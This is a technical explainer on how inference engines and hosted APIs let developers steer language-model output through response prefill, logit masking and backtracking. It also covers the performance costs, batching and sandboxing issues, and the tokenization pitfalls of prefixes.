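# Controlling language model output during inference with prefill, logit and backtracking hooks

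## How a model generates text and where a program can step in

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, the software around the network picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, often hundreds of times. This software is called the inference engine, because running a trained model is called inference. Between runs, other code can write the opening of the reply, rule out some tokens, raise or lower the probabilities of others, or check the output so far and delete part of it.

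A hook is a point in this loop where the engine calls outside code. A controller is the program that runs at the hooks and keeps its own records throughout a request. Developers use controllers to make output fit a file format, steer its tone or content, and catch errors before anyone reads them. Researchers use them to study how a model continues text it did not write. Controllers do not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

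### From a text to the next token

English tokens mostly match words, often with the preceding space attached, and a capital letter can change which token a word becomes. Words in other languages split into more tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. A controller acts on tokens, not words, so to forbid the word "yes" it may have to forbid "yes", "Yes" and "yes" with a space in front, which are usually separate entries in the vocabulary.

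One run of the network, a forward pass, gives each entry in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits $u$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate softmax with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Because all the probabilities share a denominator, changing one logit changes all of them. Masking "all" means setting its logit to minus infinity, which makes its exponential zero, so the engine cannot draw it. The probability of "the" then rises from 0.33 to 0.59, although its logit is unchanged, and the ratio between "the" and "your" stays the same. Adding 1 to a token's logit is a gentler change, which multiplies its odds against any other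 token by $e$, about 2.7.

The engine then has to choose a token. Always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) tends to produce generic, repetitive text, while sampling strictly in proportion to the probabilities picks unlikely tokens too often. The usual compromise is to divide the logits by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax. In the toy example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at $\tau = 1$ to 0.59 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 0.95 at $\tau = 0.1$. Two further settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 90%. Many engines also penalise repetition. *Deep dive into Text Generation Inference with LLMs*, part of a Hugging Face course, distinguishes a presence penalty, which is the same for any token already in the text, from a frequency penalty,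 which grows with each use. A mask has to be applied before top-k or top-p, or top-k may already have removed every token the mask allows.

Over a whole reply $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to a prompt $x$, the probabilities multiply:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_N \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the reply before position $t$. If the model gives "all" 0.44 and then, with "all" in place, gives "the" 0.77, the pair "all the" has probability 0.34. The equation is exact. Older n-gram models, as the NiuTrans textbook explains, only approximated it, since each of their factors took account of just the last few words.

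Almost everything a controller does changes one side of the bar in $P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. Supplying text changes the right side, the condition, for every later token, and a supplied token conditions those tokens exactly as a sampled one would. Changing logits replaces the factor itself at one position. The effect on the whole text is harder to predict, because a product of masked factors is generally not the model's own distribution restricted to the permitted texts.

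### The KV cache, and two meanings of "prefill"

A forward pass over a long text takes a lot of computation, most of which would repeat the previous pass. Hugging Face's *Caching* gives the example of predicting the 1,000th token, which requires information from the 999 tokens before it. Predicting the next token requires the same information again, plus information from one more token. This information is a pair of vectors, a key and a value, that each layer of the network computes for each token and that later tokens use through the attention mechanism. Engines store these vectors in the KV cache and compute new ones only for new tokens.

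*Serve Programs, Not Prompts* (Gim and Zhong, 2025) explains that in a model that runs left to right, a token's stored vectors don't depend on anything after it. They can therefore be reused safely as long as the token and the text before it stay the same, which makes backtracking practical. A program can cut the last ten tokens of a thousand and keep the first 990 entries. Changing the tenth token would force the engine to recompute everything from there on.

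The cache takes a lot of memory. *LLMRunner* (2026), a tool for measuring the performance of serving systems, gives its size for one request as proportional to $T \times L \times d$, for $T$ tokens, $L$ layers and vectors of length $d$. To put numbers on that, take 32 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and two bytes per number. A key and a value per layer then come to 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, about half a megabyte per token, and a text of 4,000 tokens fills about 2 gigabytes. Many recent models use shorter keys and values and need less. The growth is linear in the length of the text. (Hugging Face's course has memory growing with the square of the length, which is true of the full table of attention scores if an engine stores it, but not of the cache.)

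An engine fills the cache in two phases. In the prefill phase, as *FailSafe* (2025) defines it, the engine processes all the input tokens at once, builds the initial cache and produces the first output token. In the decoding phase, it processes only the newest token at each step. Every request goes through prefill in this sense, whether or not anyone intervenes.

The other meaning of "prefill" is a response prefill, which is text that a developer places at the start of the model's reply for the model to continue. Jurafsky and Martin give an example without using the term. Their prompt asks whether a review is positive or negative, offers the choices (P) and (N), and ends inside the assistant's turn with the words "I believe the best answer is: (". The open bracket makes P or N by far the most likely next token. The engine treats a response prefill as more input and processes it together with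 the question in one pass during the prefill phase, whereas the model would have needed one pass per token to write the same words.

### The loop and its three hooks

With those parts in place, the whole process fits in a few lines:

```
tokens = prompt
cache  = empty
repeat:
    HOOK 1: before the forward pass
    logits = forward_pass(tokens not yet in cache, cache)
    HOOK 2: before sampling
    token  = sample(softmax(logits / temperature))
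    tokens = tokens + token
    HOOK 3: after each token
until token is the end marker, or a hook stops the loop
```

The first pass, called the prefill phase, processes the entire prompt because none of its tokens are in the cache yet. Each later pass normally processes one token, unless a controller has added several.

At hook 1, the controller can prefill the response by adding text before the network has computed anything for the reply. Hook 2 comes after the network has computed the logits but before a token is chosen. Code that runs here is usually called a "logits processor". NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* documents one version, a function that receives the tokens so far and the logits, and edits the logits in place at every decoding step. Hook 3 comes after a token is chosen, when a checker can inspect the new token and can parse the longer text, run it or compare it with a source.

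Four things pass from one step to the next:

- the tokens themselves
- the KV cache
- the state of the sampler, which includes its random number generator and the counts behind any repetition penalty
- the state of the controller, such as its position in a grammar or a list of tokens it has rejected

When a controller backtracks, it has to remove the last entries from both the token list and the cache. It should also restore the sampler's earlier counts, or a penalty will apply to a word that is no longer in the text. It should not reset the random number generator, because if nothing else has changed, the engine will draw the same token again and the loop will never get past that point. The controller must also return to its earlier place in the grammar, but keep its record of having tried and rejected a token.

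### Two real interfaces

Michal Moskal, Madan Musuvathi and Emre Kıcıman published Microsoft Research's *Artificial Intelligence Controller Interface (AICI)* in 2024 as a prototype. An AICI controller is a small program compiled to WebAssembly, a format that runs in a sandbox, and it cannot access files or the network. It runs on the same machine as the engine and uses the CPU while the GPU runs the model. Microsoft's *AI Controller Interface*, the article that introduced the system, describes three calls for each token: `pre_process` before generation, `mid_process` during it and `post_process` after it. Together, these calls cover the six actions that recur in most designs.

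| Action | What the engine then does | AICI call that can return it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Goes on with the step unchanged | `pre_process`, `post_process` |
| Force tokens | Appends the given tokens without sampling | `mid_process` |
| Change logits | Adds a number to each token's logit, or minus infinity to forbid it | `mid_process` |
| Go back | Removes the last *n* tokens and their cache entries | `mid_process` |
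| Fork | Splits the generation into branches that share the text so far | `pre_process` |
| Stop | Ends the reply | all three |

AICI has a seventh, suspend, with which a branch sits out a round while it waits for something.

The middle call, `mid_process`, gives the controller almost all its power. It starts when the forward pass starts. While the graphics chip computes the logits, the controller computes its own list of numbers, one per vocabulary entry, and the engine adds the two lists together just before it samples. Because this work overlaps with the model's, it need not slow generation. A step takes 20 to 50 milliseconds, according to Microsoft Research, and computing a mask for a regular expression takes about 0.3. But the controller has to choose its changes without seeing the logits. This doesn't matter for a format rule, because what the format allows next depends only on the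 text so far. It does rule out a controller that steps in when the model's two best options are almost equally likely, because the controller can't detect that in time.

The last call, `post_process`, is comparatively limited. It gives the controller the token that the engine has just appended, and the controller can update its records, continue or stop. To remove the token, the controller has to wait for the next `mid_process`, by which time the GPU is already computing the following token. The developers later discussed dropping the first and last calls, because each adds a delay while two processes exchange messages, and treating "discard this token" as backtracking by one token.

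A short script in the project's documentation shows how forced and sampled text alternate. The prompt is "What are the most popular types of vehicles?", and the aim is a numbered list of exactly five, though neither the number nor the list format is in the prompt. The script forces "1.", lets the model write until the end of the line, forces "2.", and so on. The model fills in cars, motorcycles, bicycles, trucks and boats. By the engine's count, the model sampled 16 tokens and the script supplied 37, including the prompt.

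In an example from Microsoft's article, a program asks a model for 122.3 × 140.4 and uses a mask to allow only tokens that fit a pattern for numbers. The mask restricts the answer's format but doesn't ensure that the answer is correct. The pattern, as printed, would even accept a lone decimal point.

Concordance's Quote, an inference engine whose developers released its code in early 2026, divides the loop differently. It emits an event after it encodes the prompt, after each forward pass, after sampling, and after it appends a token. Controllers, which Quote calls mods, receive these events and return actions. They can force tokens, change the logits, or rewind the KV cache and rewrite what followed, and they can keep any state. The first event corresponds to hook 1, but occurs only at the start of a request. The second is hook 2. Unlike AICI's middle call, it arrives when the logits already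 exist, so a mod can base its decision on them, but the model's next step has to wait for the mod to finish.

Quote splits hook 3 into two events. The first comes after a token is sampled but before it enters the text, and the second comes after it is appended. AICI has no call at the first point. The difference is small for a checker that needs whole sentences but larger for one that can judge a single token.

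In both systems, the engine runs the loop and calls the controller at set moments. Gim and Zhong instead propose a system, Symphony, in which the user sends a program that contains the loop and calls the model through a function named `pred`. This function takes a cache and some tokens, updates the cache, and returns a probability distribution for the token after each of them. The program does its own sampling, and it forks by cloning the cache without copying the underlying vectors. It can do anything between two calls, so no fixed list of actions is necessary. The program still has to run on the server because, as Gim and Zhong point out, a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens makes each distribution about 200 kilobytes, too much to send to a user's machine for every token. This is a large part of why hooks run inside engines and so few appear in public interfaces.

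### One question through all three hooks

Suppose a developer asks a model whether 91 is prime and wants a one-word answer. This example uses invented probabilities and, for simplicity, treats "yes" and "no" as single tokens.

At hook 1, the controller adds "Answer:" to the start of the reply. The engine processes the question and this response prefill together, and the forward pass produces logits for the next token. After softmax, "yes" has probability 0.30, "no" has 0.20, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.50. Without further intervention, the model would continue with something other than "yes" or "no" half the time, perhaps "Let" or "91".

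At hook 2 the controller masks everything except the two permitted words. Their probabilities now have to add up to 1, so each is divided by 0.30 + 0.20:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{0.30}{0.50} = 0.60 \qquad P(\text{no}) = \frac{0.20}{0.50} = 0.40$$

The mask guarantees the format, but the odds of "yes" to "no" are still three to two. With the mask alone, the developer would get the wrong answer, "yes", six times in ten.

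The engine draws "yes" and appends it. At hook 3, a checker tries small divisors, finds that 91 = 7 × 13, and rejects the token. The controller goes back one token, so the text ends at "Answer:" again, and adds "yes" to its list of banned tokens. The ban should cover only this position, because a ban for the rest of the reply would prevent the model from using the word in a later explanation.

Going back takes little computation here. The engine computes a token's key and value when the token passes through the network. For "yes", that would have happened in the next step, so the cache contains nothing to remove. If the engine has kept the last set of logits, it can apply the new mask to them and sample again. Otherwise, it must run the colon through the network again to recompute them. An AICI controller would be a step slower, since it can only go back at the next `mid_process`, after the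 engine has begun a pass that includes "yes". In Quote, the checker could run at the event after sampling, when "yes" is still a candidate.

On the second attempt only "no" is left, so the reply reads "Answer: no". This is correct, but the model contributed little to it. After "Answer:" the model gave "no" a probability of 0.20. The mask doubled that, and the checker, which did the arithmetic, raised it to 1. Anyone who sees only the finished reply will think the model identified 91 as composite, when its own probabilities favored the wrong answer.

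A stricter or faulty checker could also have rejected "no". Every logit would then be minus infinity, the denominator of the softmax would be zero, and the engine would have no token to draw. A controller that can ban tokens therefore needs a rule for when none remain. It can lift the mask, go back further and try a different opening, or stop and report that it found no acceptable answer.

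## Which services and engines allow intervention, and what it costs to run

The example with 91 needs an engine that calls outside code at every step, which hosted services don't offer their customers. The provider runs the loop, and the customer gets a few request settings instead of the hooks. A response prefill acts at hook 1. Logit bias is a reduced form of hook 2 in which the developer lists some tokens with a number for each, and the engine adds those numbers to the tokens' logits at every position in the reply. Log probabilities let the developer read the scores without changing them. For structured output, the developer sends a schema, a formal description of the JSON that the reply must fit, and the provider's engine rules out tokens that would violate it. A forced tool call makes the model call a tool, a function the developer has described to it, such as a weather lookup. Almost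 the only settings for hook 3 are stop sequences, which are strings that end the reply when they appear.

### What hosted services accept

The newest models accept fewer of these settings than earlier ones. The table shows the settings available as of December 5, 2026 in Anthropic's Claude models and in Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's two main interfaces.

| Model or interface | Response prefill | Logit bias, log probabilities | Structured output | Forced tool call |
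|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Error | Not offered | Yes, with one exception | Error |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Error | Not offered | Yes | Error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Error | Not offered | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | Error | Not offered | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes, with thinking off | Not offered | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Chat Completions | No setting for it | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

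The exception in the first row applies to customers who manage their own encryption keys. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to remove the schema from their requests and use their own code to check the output.

Anthropic ended response prefill with the Claude 4.6 models. The API returns an error if a request ends with an unfinished assistant message, but it still accepts complete assistant messages earlier in the conversation. Of the 16 current models named in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, only Haiku 4.5 accepts a prefill, and only when thinking (the reasoning a model writes before its reply) is off. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, returns an error even with thinking off, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*. Sonnet 4.5 also accepted prefills, but Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) scheduled its retirement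 for November 30.

Anthropic's reason is that models now follow instructions so well that "most use cases of prefill no longer require it". It gives a different reason for a related rule about editing earlier parts of a conversation. The API sends Claude's reasoning to the developer in encrypted blocks, which the developer returns with the next request. On Fable 5.2, the API checks whether anything before a block has changed and, by default, rejects the request if it has. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains this as a defense against distillation, the training of one model on another's output, because people had edited conversations to extract the hidden reasoning. Developers can still rewrite an earlier turn, a coarse form of backtracking, by choosing to have the API drop the affected blocks. The model then continues without that reasoning and may use more tokens to compensate.

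The restriction on forced tool calls is newer. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, already had it when Fable 5.1 introduced it on September 1, 2026, as Anthropic recorded at the time. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 had it by November 9. According to Anthropic's documentation from July, the API forced a call by prefilling the assistant message, so the model could not write an explanation before the call. The same page ruled out combining forced calls with thinking.

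Anthropic's migration guides give no reason why the new models reject forced tool calls. Mandatory thinking alone doesn't explain the change, because Fable 5 always thinks and accepts forced calls, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, while Sonnet 5.5 can skip thinking before its reply and rejects them.

Haiku 5.5 still accepts forced tool calls. According to the migration guide, the response starts with the tool call and contains no thinking block, but according to a note in Anthropic's cookbook, a collection of code examples, thinking blocks may come first. Code that selects each part of the response by type works either way.

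### What the replacements guarantee

Anthropic suggests a substitute for each use of prefill, but some are weaker. Structured output controls format at least as well, since a schema constrains the whole output and a prefill fixed only the first few tokens. To skip an introduction such as "Here is the summary", developers now ask for a direct answer in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of a conversation. This makes an introduction unlikely, whereas a prefill made it impossible for the response to start with one. Anthropic recommends removing any remaining introductions afterwards.

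A developer can resume an interrupted reply by quoting the end of it in a new user message and asking the model to carry on. In the notation $P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, this moves the old text from $y_{<t}$, the reply so far, to $x$, the prompt. The model is then answering a request about the text instead of continuing its own sentence, so it may repeat a few words or begin with a remark.

For tools, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* recommends leaving the choice to the model, naming the tool in the prompt and marking it "strict". Marking a tool strict guarantees that a call's arguments fit the schema, but not that the model makes a call. On older models, developers could get both guarantees by forcing a call to a strict tool. Now an application that can't proceed without the call has to check for it and retry if it's missing. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* also lists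 structured output as an alternative, which is usually the better choice if the tool was only a way to get JSON.

### OpenAI and other providers

OpenAI's interface has never had a clear equivalent of response prefill. In OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, an assistant message has fields for text, audio, refusals and tool calls, but none that marks it as unfinished. Logit bias and log probabilities are available as parameters, but OpenAI warns that support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. OpenAI's reasoning models from o1 to GPT-5.2 rejected both. EvoLink, which sells access to models, lists log probabilities, temperature and top-p as rejected by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI didn't publish that list, so it's worth sending one test request before designing anything around it. The choice of interface also matters, because OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Sol can call tools only through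 the newer Responses interface.

Even where logit bias works, it's a poor substitute for a controller because the list of biases is fixed for the whole reply. A developer can use it to ban a word everywhere, but not to allow a bracket only where one belongs. Requesting one token at a time would let the developer send a new list for each token, but a 500-token reply would then take 500 requests, each with its own network delay and wait for a place on the server.

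Some other providers were more permissive in 2025. DeepSeek's beta interface and Mistral's chat interface each had a `prefix` setting that made the model continue the last assistant message. Google's Gemini interface had no such setting, but it could force a function call and make the reply follow a schema. These rules can change with each model release, as Anthropic's did. DeepSeek and Mistral also publish the weights of many of their models, so a developer who needs a hook the provider's interface lacks can run one of those models on an engine that has it.

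Despite their name, Anthropic's "inference hooks", which left beta in October 2026, run only once per prompt, before the model starts. They hold each prompt from a business customer until that customer's security server allows or denies it. The server can't add text to the reply or change token scores.

### Logits processors in vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM

Three widely used engines run custom code at hook 2. They differ mainly in who supplies the code and when.

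In vLLM's open-source V1 engine, which became the default in 2025, the operator loads logits processors when the server starts. A request can carry parameters for a loaded processor, such as a list of banned tokens, but no code. Each processor works on the whole batch of requests that the engine is running together. At each step, the engine first calls `update_state` with a list of the requests that have joined, left or changed place in the batch. It then calls `apply` with a table of logits, one row per request, which the processor edits. Another method declares whether the processor can ever change which token ranks first. If it can't, vLLM skips it for requests that use greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token.

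By default, V1 returns log probabilities computed before the processors run. In the example with 91, it would report the model's original probability of 0.20 for "no", although the mask had raised it to 0.40. This helps users see how far a controller has changed the output, but it is confusing if they expect the values used for sampling. A setting makes V1 return the processed values instead.

SGLang, another open-source engine, accepts intervention code as part of a request. The developer writes a Python class, converts it to a string and sends it with the prompt. The server rebuilds the class and runs it. This feature is off by default for security, so the operator has to enable it with a flag when starting the server.

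NVIDIA's engine, TensorRT-LLM, accepts a function for either one request or the whole batch. The function receives the tokens, the logits and the identifier of a CUDA stream, which is a queue of work for the GPU. The function must put its own GPU operations in that queue, because in another queue they might run before the logits are ready or after the engine has sampled.

None of these interfaces can remove a token. To backtrack, the developer has to cancel the request, send a new one with the shortened text, and rely on the engine's cache to avoid recomputing that text. The interfaces can force a token by masking every other entry in the vocabulary, but this takes a full forward pass per token. Forcing a fixed 30-token paragraph this way takes 30 passes, even though the model's scores have no effect on the result. AICI's force action appends a whole phrase and processes it in one pass.

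### Control inside the forward pass

vLLM Hook, an open-source plug-in for vLLM, sounds like one more interface of this kind, but it works inside the forward pass. It reads or changes activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between a network's layers. It can record attention patterns to detect instructions hidden in a document, or add a fixed vector to one layer's output to shift the model's behavior, a technique called activation steering. Unlike a mask, an activation change can't guarantee that a token won't appear, since the remaining layers still transform it before any scores come out. It also lasts longer. Changing one layer's output alters the keys and values that later layers store in the KV cache, so every following token is affected even if the plug-in does nothing further. Undoing it means recomputing those cache entries.

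### Running a program in place of the loop

Gim and Zhong propose Symphony, which goes further than any logits processor by letting the user's program control the generation loop. A GPU is efficient when it processes many requests together, but independent programs call the model whenever they are ready. Symphony therefore schedules at two levels, one for the programs and one for their model calls, which the server collects into batches. It also treats stored KV caches as files that a program can keep, copy and share.

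Pie, a working system that Gim, Zhong and colleagues published in 2025, implements this approach. Users write programs called inferlets, which are compiled to WebAssembly. Pie replaces the single "generate" command with separate operations for allocating cache memory, preparing input tokens, running the forward pass and choosing a token. A short inferlet with a loop can generate an ordinary chat reply. As in Symphony, a controller can act between any two operations.

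The gain is larger when a program has to wait for something, such as a reply from a weather service in the middle of a task. With a conventional engine, the request ends, the client calls the service, and a second request sends the whole conversation back. If the engine has discarded the cache by then, it must process everything again. An inferlet can make the call itself and keep its cache. Pie's developers report improvements of 1.3 to 3.4 times in latency and throughput on agent tasks like this. Plain text generation doesn't benefit from the flexibility and runs slightly slower.

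### Where the time goes

On a model with 8 billion parameters, Pie took 65.59 milliseconds per token, 2.4% longer than vLLM, which took 64.06. On a model with 1 billion parameters, the gap was 11.4%.

Most of the time in a decoding step is spent reading nearly all the model's weights from memory. At two bytes each, 8 billion weights are 16 gigabytes, with or without a controller. Pie adds time outside this forward pass. A fixed loop can go straight from one token to the next on a path its developers have optimized as a whole. Pie has to take several separate requests from the inferlet, batch each with requests from other inferlets, and return the result before the inferlet can decide what to do next. This work depends little on model size, so it takes up a small share of a 64-millisecond step but a larger share of a small model's much shorter step. The same reasoning applies to any controller,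 so a latency figure from a large model will understate the relative overhead on a small one.

AICI does most of its work during the forward pass, so it adds little delay. Its developers tested it on an A100, a data-center GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, using a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Finding the allowed tokens took 0.2 milliseconds for a rule that the output must be a passage from a given 4-kilobyte text, 0.3 for a regular expression, and 2 for the grammar of the C programming language. All three fit easily within a step of 20 to 50 milliseconds. The exchange of messages just before sampling can't overlap with the forward pass, and it added about 0.3 milliseconds per step with 10 requests in the batch and 0.7 with 40.

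The AICI and Pie figures aren't directly comparable. AICI's figures measure the time to compute a mask, most of which doesn't add to the user's wait, while Pie's measure the total time per token without a mask. The hardware and models also differ.

A controller that needs the logits loses AICI's advantage and also has to move more data. At Gim and Zhong's figure of 200 kilobytes per position, a batch of 40 must copy 8 megabytes from the GPU to the CPU at each step. A mask takes only one bit per vocabulary token, or about 12.5 kilobytes per request for a vocabulary of 100,000. Where possible, a logits processor should do its arithmetic on the GPU so that the logits can stay there.

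### Conflicts with batching

Engines add requests to a batch and remove them at almost every step, so a request in row 7 may move to row 3 when another one finishes. A processor that keeps its records by row number and misses the move will apply one user's rules to another user's text. This mistake is easy to overlook because a test with a single request can't trigger it. To prevent it, vLLM reports every row change to the processor before it computes new logits.

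All the requests in a batch share a forward pass, so a slow controller on one can delay the others. If 40 requests each call a Python function that takes 1 millisecond after the logits arrive, and the functions run one after another, they add 40 milliseconds, doubling a 40-millisecond step for the whole batch. AICI avoids this by giving each controller its own process, so controllers run in parallel as long as the machine has enough CPU cores. vLLM uses one logits processor to edit all 40 rows of logits in a single operation.

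### Conflicts with speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by drafting several tokens ahead. A small, fast model proposes perhaps four tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. If the small model gave a drafted token $x$ probability $q(x)$ and the large model gives it $p(x)$, the engine keeps it with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

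At the first rejection, the engine discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens that are more probable under the large model than under the small one. The output follows the distribution $p$ exactly, however bad the drafts are.

A mask on the small model alone therefore has no effect on the final distribution. It keeps the forbidden token out of drafts, but the replacement step supplies that token exactly as often as the large model would have chosen it, so the mask has to change $p$. A mask on the large model alone is correct but can be slow, because forbidden draft tokens are rejected. If the small model puts 20% of its probability on forbidden tokens at each position, the chance that four drafted tokens are all allowed is $0.8^4$, or about 41%, before any ordinary disagreement between the models. The engine needs to apply the mask to both models to be both correct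 and fast.

A controller with state needs a mask for each drafted position, computed as if the engine will keep the tokens before it, plus one for the token that follows the draft. Four drafted tokens therefore need five masks, which would take AICI's C grammar 10 milliseconds at 2 milliseconds each. If the engine then keeps only two of the four tokens, the controller has to return to its state after the second. A controller that assumes each call means one new token will be wrong from the first draft onward. In its 2025 releases, vLLM's V1 engine avoided the problem by not allowing custom logits processors to be combined with speculative decoding. Adding a processor to such a server means giving up the speedup from speculative decoding, which can add far more time than the processor itself takes to run.

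### Conflicts with separate prefill servers

Large services often run prefill on one group of machines and decoding on another, so that a long new prompt doesn't interrupt replies in progress. In some of these systems, the prefill server finishes by choosing the first output token and sending it to the decoding server with the cache. If the operator has installed a logits processor only on the decoding server, it won't affect that token.

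For a JSON format, the first token should be an opening brace. Without the mask, the model might write "Here" instead, and no later mask can repair that. Even if the model writes the brace, a processor that starts fresh on the decoding server may still be at the beginning of its grammar and require a second one. To prevent this, the operator can install the processor on both servers and send its state across with the cache. Alternatively, the decoding server can ignore the token it receives, rerun the last prompt token through the network, and choose the first output token itself under the full set of rules. This adds one single-token pass per request. A test on one machine won't reveal the fault, because both phases share a process there.

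### Running other people's code

A provider can accept a schema or tool name from strangers because it is data, but a controller is a program, and a badly written or malicious one could read files, contact other machines or never finish. SGLang's flag lets the server rebuild a Python class from a string, which can run any code in the string with the server's full permissions. The flag suits a research group whose members trust each other, but it should stay off on a public server.

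AICI provides stronger isolation by running each controller in its own sandboxed process, so the operator can limit its CPU use. The sandbox prevents the controller from accessing files or the network, starting threads, or reading a clock. Without a precise clock, it's much harder to infer other users' data from tiny timing differences. In the developers' experience, well-optimized code took less than twice as long to run as it would have outside the sandbox. The operator still has to limit memory and the number of times a controller may go back, because the sandbox allows an endless cycle of writing and deleting that uses the GPU.

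A processor that edits a whole batch can't isolate users from each other in this way, because it receives every request's logits in one table. An error in it can change another user's reply, so only the operator should install such code.

### What logits reveal

Logits contain information about the model as well as about the text. The last step of a typical network multiplies a vector $h$ of length $d$ by a matrix $W$ with one row per vocabulary token:

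$$u = Wh$$

The vocabulary may have 100,000 entries while $d$ is only a few thousand, so every list of logits is a mixture of the same $d$ basic patterns. Someone who collects more than $d$ lists can count the independent patterns among them and learn $d$, which providers often keep secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues did this through OpenAI's public interface. They found $d$ to be 1,024 for the model ada and 2,048 for babbage, and recovered the final matrix of each, up to a change of coordinates, for less than 20 dollars. The attack recovers only that layer of the network. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

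Full distributions are also valuable for distillation. Logits show how the model ranked every possible token at a position, so a competitor can learn more from each request than it could from the sampled token alone.

A service that wants to offer hook 2 without this exposure could follow AICI and let controllers submit changes without seeing the scores. Some information would still leak, because a user who can add any number to any logit can raise one token's logit until the model starts to choose it over another. The amount added shows the gap between the two. Limits on the size of a bias and the number of requests slow these measurements. A service that accepts only masks reveals less, since a mask doesn't change the gaps between permitted tokens.

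## Before the forward pass: writing the start of the reply

On an open-weight model, a response prefill needs no custom code inside the engine, because the developer changes only the input text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still just continues a sequence of tokens. The chat template turns a list of messages into one such sequence, with control tokens that mark where each speaker's turn starts and ends. If the sequence stops partway through the assistant's turn, the model continues from that point.

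### The procedure

```
text  = template(messages)   # ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn
text  = text + prefix
ids   = tokenize(text)       # without adding control tokens a second time
new   = generate(ids)
reply = prefix + new         # or only new, if the user should not see the prefix
```

Hugging Face's Transformers library offers two ways to do this. The developer can set `add_generation_prompt=True`, which makes the template end with the opening marker, and then append the prefix to the string. Alternatively, the developer can put the prefix in a final assistant message and set `continue_final_message=True`, which removes the end marker. Setting both options raises an error.

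Mistakes at this stage often look like faults in the model. Without the opening marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. If the end marker stays in, the prompt contains a finished reply and the model has nothing to continue. The library's text-generation pipeline treats any final assistant message as a prefill, so a developer who meant to send a complete message gets a continuation of it.

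The developer also has to decide whether to keep the prefix in the final output. In an example from Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, written when Claude models still accepted prefills, the prefix is an opening brace and the returned text starts with `"name"`. The caller has to put the brace back or the JSON won't parse. A lead-in such as "The correct option is:" can be dropped before anyone sees it. A prefix such as "I have checked these figures" is a bad idea even if the user never sees it, because nobody has checked them and the model will continue as if somebody had.

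### Why a few tokens can redirect a whole reply

Split a reply into an opening $o$ and the rest $r$:

$$P(o, r \mid x) = P(o \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, o)$$

A prefill sets the probability of the reply's opening tokens to 1 and doesn't change the probability of what follows, given that opening. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model asked for product data starts with a brace 2% of the time and with "Here" or "Sure" the rest of the time, and that once it has written the brace, it completes valid JSON 97% of the time. About 2 replies in 100 are then bare JSON without a prefill, compared with 97 in 100 with the brace as a prefill.

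The developer could get the same distribution by generating replies without a prefix and keeping only those that start with a brace, which would take about 50 attempts per reply kept. Prefilling the brace therefore only selects among replies the model could already write. This selection becomes less reliable as $P(o \mid x)$ shrinks, because the model has had less training on text that continues from such an opening. The two methods are also equivalent only if the model might have sampled the prefix's tokens itself, which may not be true even when the prefix looks like normal text.

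### Prefixes that end inside a token

In *The Art of Prompt Design*, Lundberg and Ribeiro gave StableLM, a small model, the start of a web link ending in "http:". The model added a space before the two slashes, which broke the link. When they removed the colon, the model wrote a valid address.

The model's vocabulary has a single token for "://", and the tokenizer nearly always used it in the training text, so a separate colon token is evidence that two slashes do not follow. The vocabulary has 34 tokens that start with a colon, and ending a prefix with the colon token makes the text of the 33 longer ones unlikely. About 70% of the 10,000 most common tokens can be extended into a longer token.

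A trailing space causes the same trouble in English, where most word tokens include the space before them. When the prompt "I read a book about" ended with a space, StableLM put stray strikethrough marks around the next word. Anthropic's interface rejected prefills that ended in a space.

Stopping in the middle of a word is just as bad. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with OLMo2-1B. After the prompt "Hello wor", the model gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, whereas after "Hello" alone it gives " world" about 0.03. Adding three correct letters makes "world" 60 times less likely because the tokenizer never splits the word after "wor".

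A developer can check a prefix by tokenizing it together with a likely continuation and comparing the result with the two tokenized separately:

$$\text{encode}(\text{prefix} + \text{continuation}) = \text{encode}(\text{prefix}) + \text{encode}(\text{continuation})$$

If the two sides differ, some token would normally cross the boundary. Ordinary chat avoids this problem because the control token that opens the assistant's turn can't merge with the text after it. A response prefill moves the boundary into the reply, where the problem returns.

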